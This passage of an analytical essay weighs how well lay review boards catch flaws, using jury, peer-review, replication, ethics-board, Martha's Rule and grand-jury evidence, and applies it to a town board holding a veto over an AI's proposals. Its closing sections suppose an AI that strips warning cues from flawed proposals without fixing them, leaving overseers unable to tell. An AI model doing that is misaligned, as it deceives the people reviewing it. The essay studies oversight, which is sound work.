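Other cues do seem to influence people. *Judging Psychology Experts* (2012), a dissertation, asked 150 judges and attorneys and 468 students whether an expert was qualified to testify, based on a curriculum vitae alone. The legal professionals chose no better than the students but were more confident. Both groups seemed to rely on signs such as whether the expert had testified before. Past testimony is a reliable sign only if the judges who admitted it assessed the expert well.

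*The Gatekeeper Effect* found that people were less critical of expert evidence when it was presented in a trial than when they saw the same evidence elsewhere. Telling them that the judge had evaluated it had no further effect, probably because they already assumed so. If the judge lets weak evidence through and the jury takes its presence in court as a sign of quality, two layers of review may catch few more errors than one. Likewise, a town council that approves whatever the reservoir board has approved would add little protection.

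People look beyond signs such as credentials when they can ask questions. Hans describes a study of fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. They asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% were about credentials or experience and a third were about causation. Hans takes this as evidence that jurors engage with the substance. But the experiments show that people can do so and still overlook a serious flaw.

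### Predicting which findings will replicate

A finding replicates if another team repeats the study and gets the same result. Replication projects in the social sciences have tested many expert claims this way, so researchers can show those claims to people who don't know which ones replicated. A failed replication is a reasonable stand-in for a flaw, though it doesn't prove the original was wrong, since the second study may have been the faulty one.

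Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested 233 people without a PhD in psychology on 27 prominent findings. Of the findings, 14 had replicated and 13 had not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. Participants read a short, plain-language description of each study and predicted whether it would replicate. They were right 59% of the time.

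A second group also saw the Bayes factor, a number that measures how strongly the original data supported the hypothesis, with a translation into words such as "moderate evidence". This group was 67% accurate. If participants had been equally ready to answer yes and no, those figures would mean a $d'$ of about 0.5 without the evidence summary and 0.9 with it. But they leaned towards predicting success, so they caught fewer of the failures than their accuracy suggests.

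Pooling the predictions worked much better. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary by the researchers themselves, sorts the findings by how strongly the whole group agreed:

| Group's view | Replicated | Did not replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement that it would replicate | 9 | 1 |
| No clear agreement | 5 | 8 |
| Strong agreement that it would not | 0 | 4 |

Using these ratings, a group that vetoed only the findings it strongly doubted would catch 4 of the 13 failures (31%) and reject none of the 14 successes. If it vetoed every finding it did not strongly believe, it would catch 12 failures (92%) and reject 5 successes (36%). Both results are good for laypeople, but the sample is small, and the researchers knew the outcomes when they divided the findings into these categories. The group's ratings also include those of the people who had seen how strong the evidence was.

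The group may also have needed the plain-language descriptions. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) left these out in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*. They showed 405 online workers original text from 89 psychology papers, of which 36 had replicated and 53 had not. About 50 people read each paper's title, abstract and description of one experiment, without its results.

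The group's lowest average prediction for any paper was a 58% chance of replicating. If the group had refused the papers it thought more likely to fail than to replicate, it would have refused none of the 89, and its catch rate and false rejection rate would both have been zero. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the papers the group trusted more were, if anything, slightly less likely to replicate.

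Laziness doesn't explain this result, since workers spent a median of 29 minutes on each pair of papers and 92% of responses gave the correct number of participants in the study. Part of the problem may be that workers trusted papers they could follow. When they said the main claim was very clear, they gave it a 74% chance of replicating on average, and 32% of those papers replicated. When they had no idea what a paper was claiming, they gave it a 61% chance, and 52% replicated. These figures imply that the response "very clear" was about 1.4 times as common for papers that failed as for papers that replicated. With only 89 papers, the true ratio could easily be 1, but there is no sign that clarity was a good reason to trust a paper.

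Wang and colleagues list other differences that could explain the gap between the two experiments. Most of Hoogeveen's participants were first-year students in Amsterdam, her set of findings had a higher replication rate, and the original text may have looked rigorous, as the reservoir AI's file would.

### Judging a language model's answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions came from a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and others were trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong.

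The researchers measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.3. If they had wrongly rejected 6% of the correct answers, they would have rejected about 11% of the wrong ones.

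The probability a model assigned internally to its own answer was a much better guide to whether the answer was wrong. It scored between 0.75 and 0.78, a $d'$ of roughly 1. At the same false rejection rate, a reviewer who could see that probability would have rejected about 30% of the wrong answers. The explanations did not give the reader most of this information.

In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations ranging from a single sentence saying how sure the model was to a passage of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues' AI reviewers, by contrast, rejected more when accounts were longer. In both cases, length changed the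 threshold for acceptance but added no useful information.

Participants trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a reviewer can use a simple admission of doubt, provided that the proposer admits doubt when it has reason to.

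Participants who answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Wording the model's answers to match its confidence didn't improve participants' answers. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful but lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one. A veto only requires recognising the doubtful answer, so participants would probably have been more useful with a veto than as substitutes for the model.

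These models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. A smaller share of refusals would therefore catch a real error, and there is no reason to think the remaining errors are easier for a layperson to see.

### Ethics boards

In the United States, a research ethics board must approve most experiments on people. Federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including at least one scientist and one person whose main concerns are not scientific, so these boards have more expertise than the reservoir board.

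In 2009, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, tested three boards that review research for a fee. They invented a company and a gel that surgeons would leave in the abdomen after an operation to prevent scar tissue. The gel's design had several features that regulators associate with high-risk devices. Two boards refused the proposed human trial because of safety concerns, and the third approved it.

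Two of the three boards caught the flaws, a rate of 67%, but with so few boards the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. The investigators sent no sound proposal for comparison, so the test can't measure the false rejection rate. The third board's failure is more informative, because it did not check the application's claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the gel for sale. A real earlier approval by a competent body is a good sign that a proposal is sound, and the board could have checked this claim without scientific knowledge.

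In a larger test reported in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three research plans with flawed designs and incomplete consent forms to ethics boards at 32 university medical centres, of which 22 took part. They mainly found that the boards applied ethical, scientific and consent standards inconsistently to the same plans.

Inconsistency like this matters even when boards reject a flawed plan. In a single vote, a refusal counts as a catch whatever the reason. But if a board objects to the wording of the consent form and misses the faulty design, the researchers can fix the form and resubmit the plan. The reservoir board has the same problem if it gives its reasons for refusal and the AI is allowed to revise its proposal. A fair test would therefore follow each refused plan until the proposer gives up or the board approves it.

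### How much does expertise add?

Peer reviewers, the specialists who assess papers for scientific journals, show how many flaws we could expect a reviewer who understands the work to find. In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and about one in six found none.

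In a larger experiment reported in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent about 600 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received training between papers, but it had only a small effect.

A reviewer with a veto can refuse a paper after finding one serious error. If a paper has eight errors and the reviewer has an independent 25% chance of finding each, the reviewer will find at least one 90% of the time. Godlee's reviewers achieved a similar rate. But a proposal with only one serious error would get past that reviewer three times out of four. Proposals from a capable AI system will probably have few errors each, so 25% is the better guide to the share an expert would stop.

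Reviewers may also have noticed errors they didn't report, especially after finding enough to reject the paper. Neither experiment included a clean copy of the same paper, so we don't know how often the reviewers would have found fault with sound work.

Expertise seems to help more with predicting replications, though the advantage varies. Wang and colleagues cite surveys in which researchers correctly predicted 58% of the results in the project that supplied their 89 papers, and 86% and 67% in the two projects that supplied Hoogeveen's. The 58% is no better than predicting that all 89 papers would fail to replicate, which would have been right 60% of the time. The retired microbiologist on the reservoir board would be worth having, but if she performed like these reviewers, she would miss most flaws she had only one chance to notice.

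### Which results apply to a reviewer with only cues?

The table lists the rates. In two of the tests, reviewers gave ratings, so the catch rates for those tests assume a threshold at which reviewers would refuse 6% of sound work.

| Reviewers and task | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges: study with no control group | 89% | 83% |
| Judges: study with a confound | 83% | 83% |
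| Judges: study open to experimenter bias | 76% | 83% |
| Attorneys: all versions of the study | About 95% | About 95% |
| Jurors: study with no control group | 25% | 6% (assumed) |
| Jurors: study with a confound or open to bias | 14% | 6% (assumed) |
| Lay group: 27 findings in plain language, lenient rule | 31% | 0% |
| Lay group: the same findings, strict rule | 92% | 36% |
| Lay group: 89 papers in the original wording | 0% | 0% |
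| Individuals: language models' answers | 11% | 6% (assumed) |
| Three ethics boards: invented gel | 67% | Not measured |
| Peer reviewers: planted errors in papers | 25–33% of errors | Not measured |

We can learn little from the courtroom experiments about how well cues work, because the researchers planted the flaws without changing a study's outward signs. The experiments do show that people without scientific training can't make up for a lack of cues by reading carefully. We can also learn little about cues from the peer reviewers' results, which mainly show how far careful reading gets someone with scientific training.

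Hoogeveen's lay group had more than cues to go on because, like the people who rated news headlines, they could compare a claim with their own experience. A board that could not understand the rest of the file could still use a verbal summary of the evidence, such as "moderate evidence", and adding this summary raised accuracy from 59% to 67%. However, somebody who understood the statistics had to produce it, and the board would want that person to be independent of the AI.

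The studies using the original papers and the language models' answers are closer to the board's situation, since most participants couldn't assess the content. These participants seem to have relied partly on the text's clarity or length, neither of which helped them identify errors. The test with the invented gel also included a cue, since the application falsely claimed official clearance, which any member of the board could have checked with a phone call.

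None of these tests varied whether a proposal was irreversible, whether advisors disagreed about it or whether it was unusually urgent, so they don't show how many flaws a board would catch by looking for those three signs. They do suggest that a board without such a list will rely on other signs, including some that a proposer can easily add, such as length and a confident tone.

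## What have lay review bodies caught?

Patients' relatives, jurors and appointed citizens already hold powers like the reservoir board's. Unlike in the experiments, their decisions have real stakes and nobody planted the flaws in the proposals. But most records of these decisions show only how often a body intervened, and few show whether it was right.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021. Her family had repeatedly warned staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. In response, the National Health Service (NHS) has been introducing Martha's Rule since 2024. If a patient is deteriorating and nobody seems to be acting on it, the patient, a relative or a member of staff can call a helpline to get an urgent review by clinicians from outside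 the ward team.

Callers under Martha's Rule can't insist on a particular test or treatment, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026). The ward in effect proposes to carry on as before, and a call blocks that until somebody else has examined the patient. Relatives may know nothing about sepsis, but they know how the patient normally talks, eats and breathes.

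Martha's Rule helplines received 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, of which 5,660 (30%) concerned acute deterioration, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that 749 calls led to a transfer to more intensive or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment, so about 18% of all calls led to one of these changes.

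That 18% is a kind of precision. To work out the catch rate, we would also need the number of neglected, deteriorating patients for whom nobody called, which nobody has counted. If there were 3,000, the callers' catch rate was about 53%, and if there were 60,000, it was about 5%. Calls are rare. Helplines took 1,180 in March 2026, while English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients in a typical month.

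Some of the callers were professionals, and they were right more often. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the first 13,481 calls:

| Caller | Calls | Share concerning acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Hospital staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff may be better at recognising deterioration, or they may wait until they are surer before going over a colleague's head. Precision alone can't distinguish these explanations. NHS England doesn't say how many calls from each group changed the patient's care, so the figure for lay callers alone could be below 18%. But more than a third of the calls that didn't concern acute deterioration still raised a clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a medication issue.

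Callers also provided information that the hospital's early warning scores lacked. Nurses routinely calculate these scores from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. For 81% of the deteriorating patients whose score was on record before the call, the score was too low to trigger one. Yet 69% of those patients were then transferred or had their treatment changed, though ward staff might have noticed some of them later anyway.

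Precision has fallen as the scheme has grown. In its first 16 months, 34% of calls identified acute deterioration, according to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026). Subtracting the older totals from the newer ones gives 26% for January to March 2026 and 23% for April to July. The share of calls that changed a patient's care fell much less, from 19% to 16%. More hospitals have joined and more families know about the number, so people may now be calling on weaker suspicions. That would lower precision but raise the catch rate, which is probably worthwhile when a false alarm takes up one visit from a clinician.

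A call under Martha's Rule sends a clinician to find out whether the alarm was justified, unlike a refusal by the reservoir board. Information is missing about the patients for whom nobody calls, but researchers have begun to collect it. The *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, from NIHR, England's public funder of health research, describes a three-year study that will examine deaths and intensive care admissions at every participating hospital. In three separate weeks, hospitals will also record all their deteriorating patients, whether or not anybody called, which would make it possible to estimate the share for whom somebody did. NIHR still treats it as an open question whether the scheme reduces deterioration.

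### Grand juries in the United States

A federal grand jury decides whether prosecutors may charge somebody with a serious crime. According to Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries*, its 16 to 23 local residents meet in secret and normally hear only the prosecutors and their witnesses. At least 12 jurors must agree that there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Five jurors can therefore block a charge when 16 attend, but it takes 12 when 23 attend.

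Lay review bodies have very rarely caught errors. In fiscal 2016, the last year for which the government published figures, grand juries refused to indict six people and indicted 55,227, or about one refusal for every 9,200 indictments. Refusals averaged 15 a year over the preceding decade and peaked at 23 in 2007, when federal authorities began 68,413 criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026).

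A more famous statistic, repeated in ABA Journal's *Grand juries almost always indict, federal stats show*, is that federal grand juries refused to indict in 11 of 162,000 cases in 2010. This exaggerates the contrast, because 162,000 is the number of people prosecuted in federal courts by any route. The data don't show how many indictments prosecutors asked for, as The Hill's *Not all grand juries are created equal* points out.

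Grand jury refusals to indict became news in 2025. Grand juries declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video about unlawful military orders. Two refused to indict New York's attorney general, Letitia James, after a judge threw out an earlier indictment over the prosecutor's appointment. CBS News reported that another refused to indict a man accused of throwing a sandwich at a federal agent, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that three in a row refused to indict one woman for assault. In October 2026 a Washington grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified to Congress about President Trump's conduct during the Capitol riot. The Los Angeles Times' *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter as its sources.

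Nobody knows the new refusal rate. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers found that courts reported refusals inconsistently, and it considers its own count too low. Even 100 refusals a year would equal only about 0.2% of indictments, so the change may not be noticeable outside a handful of prominent cases, where it is dramatic.

There are three plausible reasons for it, and they have different implications for the reservoir board.

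The refusals may have become more common because the proposals got worse, even if the jurors were no more alert than before. *Grand Juries* (Hockeimer and Gershel, 2026) connects the refusals to reports that the Justice Department had weakened its internal vetting of politically sensitive cases. According to Just Security, one judge said that federal prosecutors in Washington had dropped more cases in two months than in the previous ten years.

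The jurors may also have stopped trusting the proposer. According to The Washington Times (2026), a retired federal judge who could not recall one refusal in almost 20 years on the bench attributed the change to citizens' unwillingness to accept the administration's claims. In signal detection terms, this would be a shift in the jurors' threshold. Some may also have refused for political reasons, since Washington votes overwhelmingly Democratic.

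Alternatively, the jurors may have known more than the prosecutors told them. Anybody could watch the lawmakers' video or Hutchinson's televised testimony, and residents of Washington had seen federal agents at work in their streets. Jurors normally know only what the prosecutor presents about a case. Here they could compare his account with other information, which would have made them better at telling weak cases from strong ones.

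In two of the Washington cases, prosecutors responded to the refusals by charging the defendants with misdemeanours, which don't need a grand jury. Trial juries acquitted both the man with the sandwich and the woman whose case three grand juries had rejected. The acquittals are some evidence that the refusals were right, though a trial jury requires much more proof than a grand jury, and the trial jurors came from the same city as the grand jurors. The cases also show how easily a proposer can get around a veto, since prosecutors may ask another grand jury or choose a charge that doesn't need one.

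### Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions

Grand jurors can stop a prosecution, while Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions can force one. When prosecutors decide to drop a case, a victim or complainant can ask a commission to review the decision. Each commission consists of 11 voters chosen by lot, who serve for six months. They see the prosecutors' file and can ask the prosecutors to explain the decision. The proposal they review is to drop the case, and until 2009 they could only advise against it. Since then, a court appoints lawyers to prosecute the case if at least eight of the 11 vote for charges, the prosecutors refuse again, and at least eight vote for charges a second time.

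The double vote is hard to pass. If 60% of citizens who saw a file would favour charges, and members voted independently, a commission would reach eight votes for charges about 30% of the time. Two separate commissions would both do so about 9% of the time.

Commissions review roughly 2,000 cases a year, and between 2009 and 2019 they forced only nine prosecutions, of 13 people. Two ended in convictions, of a judo instructor whose pupil suffered a serious injury and of a small-town mayor who had assaulted a bar worker. Five ended in acquittals, and courts dismissed the other two without deciding guilt, one because too much time had passed and one because nobody could serve the papers on a Chinese boat captain. Two convictions in seven verdicts is far below the country's usual conviction rate of more than 99%.

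The commissions were not necessarily wrong in the other five cases. Prosecutors had already dropped each one twice, so only cases they thought they would lose could reach this stage. The commissions were also deciding whether a court should hear each case, and citizens may reasonably think it should even if they aren't sure the defendant is guilty.

In 2008 TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, received an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the site, but it did not build defences against one. After the 2011 disaster, prosecutors thought they couldn't prove that three former TEPCO executives should have foreseen it. Two panels of citizens disagreed, and the case went to trial. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019, and the Supreme Court let the outcome stand in 2025. But the trial put the estimate and the company's internal discussions on the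 public record, which some scholars of Japanese law consider valuable whatever the verdict.

A commission's decision can be only as reliable as the file it reviews. The file on Ichiro Ozawa, one of the country's most powerful politicians, included a prosecutor's interview report describing exchanges that had never taken place. The commission had no way of knowing this, and it forced a prosecution that ended in acquittal.

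The commissions may have had more influence by persuading prosecutors than by overruling them. Over seven decades, commissions reviewed well over 150,000 cases. In some 1,500 of them, prosecutors brought charges after a commission criticised their decision not to, and courts convicted most of those defendants. The citizens only had to persuade an expert to look again, much as a Martha's Rule caller does.

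### Do juries agree with judges?

A trial jury also rules on a prosecutor's proposal, but unlike a grand jury it hears the other side. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges to say, for 3,576 criminal jury trials, how they would have decided the case themselves. They published the answers in *The American Jury* in 1966:

| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts | Jury can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
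| Judge would acquit | 13.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Judge would convict | 16.9% | 62.0% | 4.4% |

Judge and jury agreed in about 75% of trials. That is only 16 percentage points more than the 59% expected if both had reached their verdicts at random, in the same proportions. Juries acquitted in 20% of the cases where the judge would have convicted, and these cases made up most of the disagreements.

If the judges were always right, juries caught 80% of the prosecutions that should have failed and rejected 20% of the sound ones, a $d'$ of about 1.7. But judges make mistakes too, and we can't tell from the agreement rate who made them. If judge and jury were equally accurate and erred independently, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 86% of the time. If the same lying witness fooled both, they would agree on the wrong verdict, so their accuracy would be lower than 86%.

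In 2005 Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with felony trials from four American jurisdictions and found that judges and juries agreed at almost the same rate as before. They asked jurors as well as judges how strong and how complicated the evidence was. Complicated evidence did little to explain the disagreements, though it should have if jurors were getting lost in cases that judges could follow. The researchers concluded that judges need less evidence to convict. That seems to be the main difference between judges and juries, at least in ordinary criminal cases, where the evidence is mostly about what people did and said.

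In 2007, the statistician Bruce Spencer used the same trials to estimate how often juries were right, without assuming that the judge was right. He estimated that juries were right at most 87% of the time. With stronger assumptions, he estimated that they convicted about 25% of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted about 14% of guilty defendants. So juries caught perhaps three-quarters of the prosecutions that should have failed, give or take about 14 percentage points.

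Juries acquitted in 30% of the trials Kalven and Zeisel studied, while grand juries drawn from the same kind of people almost never refuse to indict. The main reason is probably that most defendants plead guilty, so only contested cases reach trial. The lower standard of proof for an indictment explains some of the remaining difference. Grand jurors also have to think of every objection themselves, without the defense lawyer who challenges the prosecutor's case at trial.

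### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

The closest historical parallel to the reservoir board is the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted a laboratory for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA experiments, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another. Some biologists feared that an engineered microbe might escape and spread disease. The city council asked for a moratorium, and the city set up the review board to advise it. The eight members, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, included a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a businessman who chaired the meetings, and a university teacher with a background in philosophy.

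The board heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and spent about a hundred hours on the question over roughly four months. At one session, held like a trial, advocates for and against the research presented their cases and questioned each other while the members listened as a jury. The members could therefore rely on rival biologists to find the weak points in Harvard's argument, then see whether anybody had an answer.

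In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, on conditions stricter than the federal guidelines. These included training for laboratory workers, tests to confirm the strain of the host bacteria, monitoring for escaped organisms, and a city biohazards committee. The council wrote the recommendations into law the following month. With only a veto, the board would have had to choose between the federal rules and no research.

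The decision to approve has held up well. The feared epidemics never came, and the federal government began relaxing its own rules in 1978 as scientists concluded that the dangers were smaller than they had thought. For the same reason, the extra conditions may have caught nothing. They cost little, and biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge in large numbers, some of them apparently glad of clear rules. But this is a single decision, and a board that had approved on the first evening would have been just as right about the main question.

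It also had more time per proposal than the reservoir board has. After a hundred hours, the Cambridge members understood a good deal about the proposal, so they were no longer using a veto without understanding. To spend that long on each of the reservoir board's fifty proposals a year, every member would have to work 5,000 hours, nearly three full-time jobs.

### Lay members of research ethics boards

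Outsiders contribute less when they sit among experts. Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded meetings of ethics boards at leading American medical centres and reported in 2012 that community members, who had no tie to the institution, spoke less than other members and were seldom assigned to present studies. When they did speak, they tended to focus on consent forms and how volunteers would understand them.

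Laypeople are good judges of whether other laypeople can understand a form, so it makes sense for them to review the forms. That review doesn't check the science, though. The community members presumably had little to add about dosage, and if they voted against a study on scientific grounds, they would usually have been following a colleague. The recordings show what members said, but nobody followed the studies to see which objections had prevented harm. Researchers could at least mark the answers of the ethics boards that received planted flaws.

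### Does a high approval rate prove rubber-stamping?

People often cite a body's high approval rate as proof that it isn't really reviewing anything. A stark example involves judges, who are trained reviewers. In a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article, Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley analysed tens of thousands of search warrant applications in Utah, where police submit them to judges electronically. Judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one application in ten was approved within a minute of being opened.

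A judge could fairly reply that many warrants are routine. An application to take blood from a suspected drunk driver may follow a standard form, and somebody who has read hundreds of them knows which parts to check. Police officers also learn what judges want. The Utah judges did send back 7% of applications, but roughly five in seven of those later succeeded, so a refusal was usually a request for a better application.

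The arithmetic supports neither side by itself. Let $R$ be the share of proposals that a reviewer refuses. It is made up of the flawed ones it catches and the sound ones it rejects by mistake:

$$R = h\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \le \frac{R}{p}.$$

A low refusal rate therefore puts a ceiling on the catch rate $h$, but the height of the ceiling depends on the base rate $p$. Here a flawed proposal is one that lacks probable cause:

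| Reviewer | Refusal rate | Highest possible catch rate if 1 in 1,000 is flawed | If 1 in 100 is flawed | If 1 in 10 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grand juries, 2016 | 0.011% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Utah judges, final decision | 2% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Utah judges, first attempt | 7% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The Utah judges could have caught every bad application if one in 100 was bad, but if one in ten was bad, their final rejections stopped at most a fifth of the bad ones. The limit is much lower for grand juries. They could have caught at least half of the 2016 cases without probable cause only if fewer than one in 4,600 of the cases the Justice Department brought lacked it.

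The Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors not to bring charges unless the evidence will probably be enough to convict, as Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) points out. Conviction takes proof beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than the probable cause needed to indict. If prosecutors follow the manual, grand juries should see hardly any cases they ought to refuse, and even a panel of law professors would approve nearly everything. Reason, a libertarian magazine very critical of the recent cases, takes the refusals as a sign that prosecutors have been ignoring the rule.

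The events of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the simplest version of the rubber-stamp theory, that grand juries approve whatever prosecutors bring. Under the same procedure, grand juries that had refused to indict six times in an earlier year refused repeatedly once there was public reason to doubt the prosecutors. But those cases were already in the newspapers. Grand juries indict almost two people for every hour they sit, and jurors would have no such warning about a weak case against an unknown person.

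A reviewer can cause a high approval rate by deterring weak proposals. If police officers expected judges to refuse every weak application, they would stop submitting them, and the judges would then approve everything. Prosecutors may likewise drop weak cases because they fear the trial that follows, so the grand jury has few weak cases to reject. For the same reason, nobody can tell how much a reviewer with a perfect approval rate contributes until the reviewer is removed or the proposer becomes careless.

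An outsider can tell whether a low refusal rate reflects careful proposers or careless reviewers by rechecking the approvals. Suppose Utah gave a random sample of approved applications to other judges, with an hour for each. Out of every 1,000 applications, the first judges approved 980 and refused 20. If all 20 refusals were right and the second reading suggested that 10 of the 980 approved applications were bad, the first judges caught two-thirds of the bad applications. If it suggested that 180 were bad, they caught a tenth.

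## What happens to the catch rate when the proposer sees further than the reviewer?

Suppose the reservoir AI improves until it foresees the effects of its proposals far better than anybody in the town. The board keeps the same members and watches for the same warning signs, but its veto will probably protect the town less than before. Flawed proposals become rarer, the remaining flaws show fewer of those signs, and some of the best proposals start to look like mistakes.

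### Flaws become rarer

With a catch rate of 60%, a false rejection rate of 6% and a base rate of 2%, the board's veto breaks even when a flawed proposal does about 5 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If only one proposal in 1,000 is flawed, the same formula gives

$$\frac{L}{G} \;>\; \frac{0.06}{0.60}\times\frac{0.999}{0.001} \;\approx\; 100.$$

Over twenty years, the board would refuse about 60 sound proposals in return for a 60% chance of stopping the only flawed one.

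A board that noticed the change would do best to relax its standard. When 2% of proposals were flawed and the harm was 15 times the good, the ideal board refused 6% of sound proposals. If the proposer is so good that only 0.1% of proposals are flawed, and the stakes are the same, the ideal board refuses only about 0.06% of sound proposals and catches about 8% of flawed ones, so it approves almost everything.

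Flaws may also do more harm as they become rarer, since a town that trusts its AI will probably let it make bigger decisions. If the one remaining flaw did 20 times as much harm as an earlier one, the veto would be worth about as much as before. So as flaws become rarer, the case for voting on pumping schedules weakens much sooner than the case for voting on microbes.

The board would also find it hard to confirm that the base rate had fallen. Even if every flaw came to light after approval, the board would need about 3,000 approvals without a failure, or sixty years of votes, to be 95% confident that fewer than one approved proposal in 1,000 is flawed. Sixty towns using the same AI could collect that evidence in a year by pooling their records, provided their reservoirs and proposals were similar.

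### The remaining flaws carry fewer cues

The AI can see nearly everything the board can see. It knows that microbes breed, and it may be able to predict the ecologist's objections. If it rechecks its drafts because of these signs, the flaws it removes will mostly be ones the board would have caught.

Suppose 100 drafts are flawed and 60 of them show a cue. The AI removes 90% of the flaws that show a cue and half of the others, which leaves 6 flawed drafts with a cue and 20 without. The board now catches 6 of the 26, so its catch rate falls from 60% to 23%. Sound proposals look the same as before, so the board still refuses 6% of them, and the likelihood ratio of a refusal drops from 10 to less than 4.

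The town is better off all the same. Out of 1,000 proposals, the board used to receive 20 flawed ones and let 8 through. Now it receives about 5 and lets 4 through. But the veto now stops only about one flawed proposal instead of 12 and still blocks about 60 sound ones, so it breaks even only if a flawed proposal does about 50 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

A much worse AI could leave the board with almost the same record of refusals. Suppose the AI learned to remove 90% of the cues from its flawed proposals without fixing the flaws. The board would again refuse about 60 proposals, about one of them flawed, but 19 flawed proposals would get through instead of 4. The board can't tell from its refusals alone whether the AI has removed the flaws or only the cues.

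Some evidence suggests that a stronger system's mistakes tend to be ones that people can't spot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with laypeople on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the laypeople's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. These figures imply that people got about 60% of the questions right when the model did, but only about 29% when the model was wrong. Some questions are hard for everybody, which is enough to produce this pattern even if the AI never checks its drafts for cues.

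People's errors overlapped less with the model's in two of the tests on spotting deceptive behaviour. People detected social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the model detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

### Good proposals look strange

In March 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul. Commentators first took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake. DeepMind later said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. A reviewer who vetoed any move that looked wrong to experts would have blocked it.

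Unfamiliarity is a useful sign of a flaw when the proposer is about as good as the reviewer's experts, because those experts already know most of the good ideas. Suppose half of flawed proposals and 5% of sound ones look strange to the town's engineers, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the AI improves until 40% of its sound proposals look strange, while half of its flawed ones still do, the ratio falls to 1.25. A board that refused everything strange would then refuse 392 of 980 sound proposals instead of 49.

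The strange proposals would also be the worst ones to lose, because the town's own engineers could have come up with many of the familiar ones. A board that rejects proposals for being strange loses most of what the AI adds.

But a strange move isn't necessarily a good one. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move of his own, and AlphaGo replied with several moves that looked like mistakes and were, and it lost. Anyone who had learned from the second game to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been wrong to trust these.

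### When should a better-informed AI ask at all?

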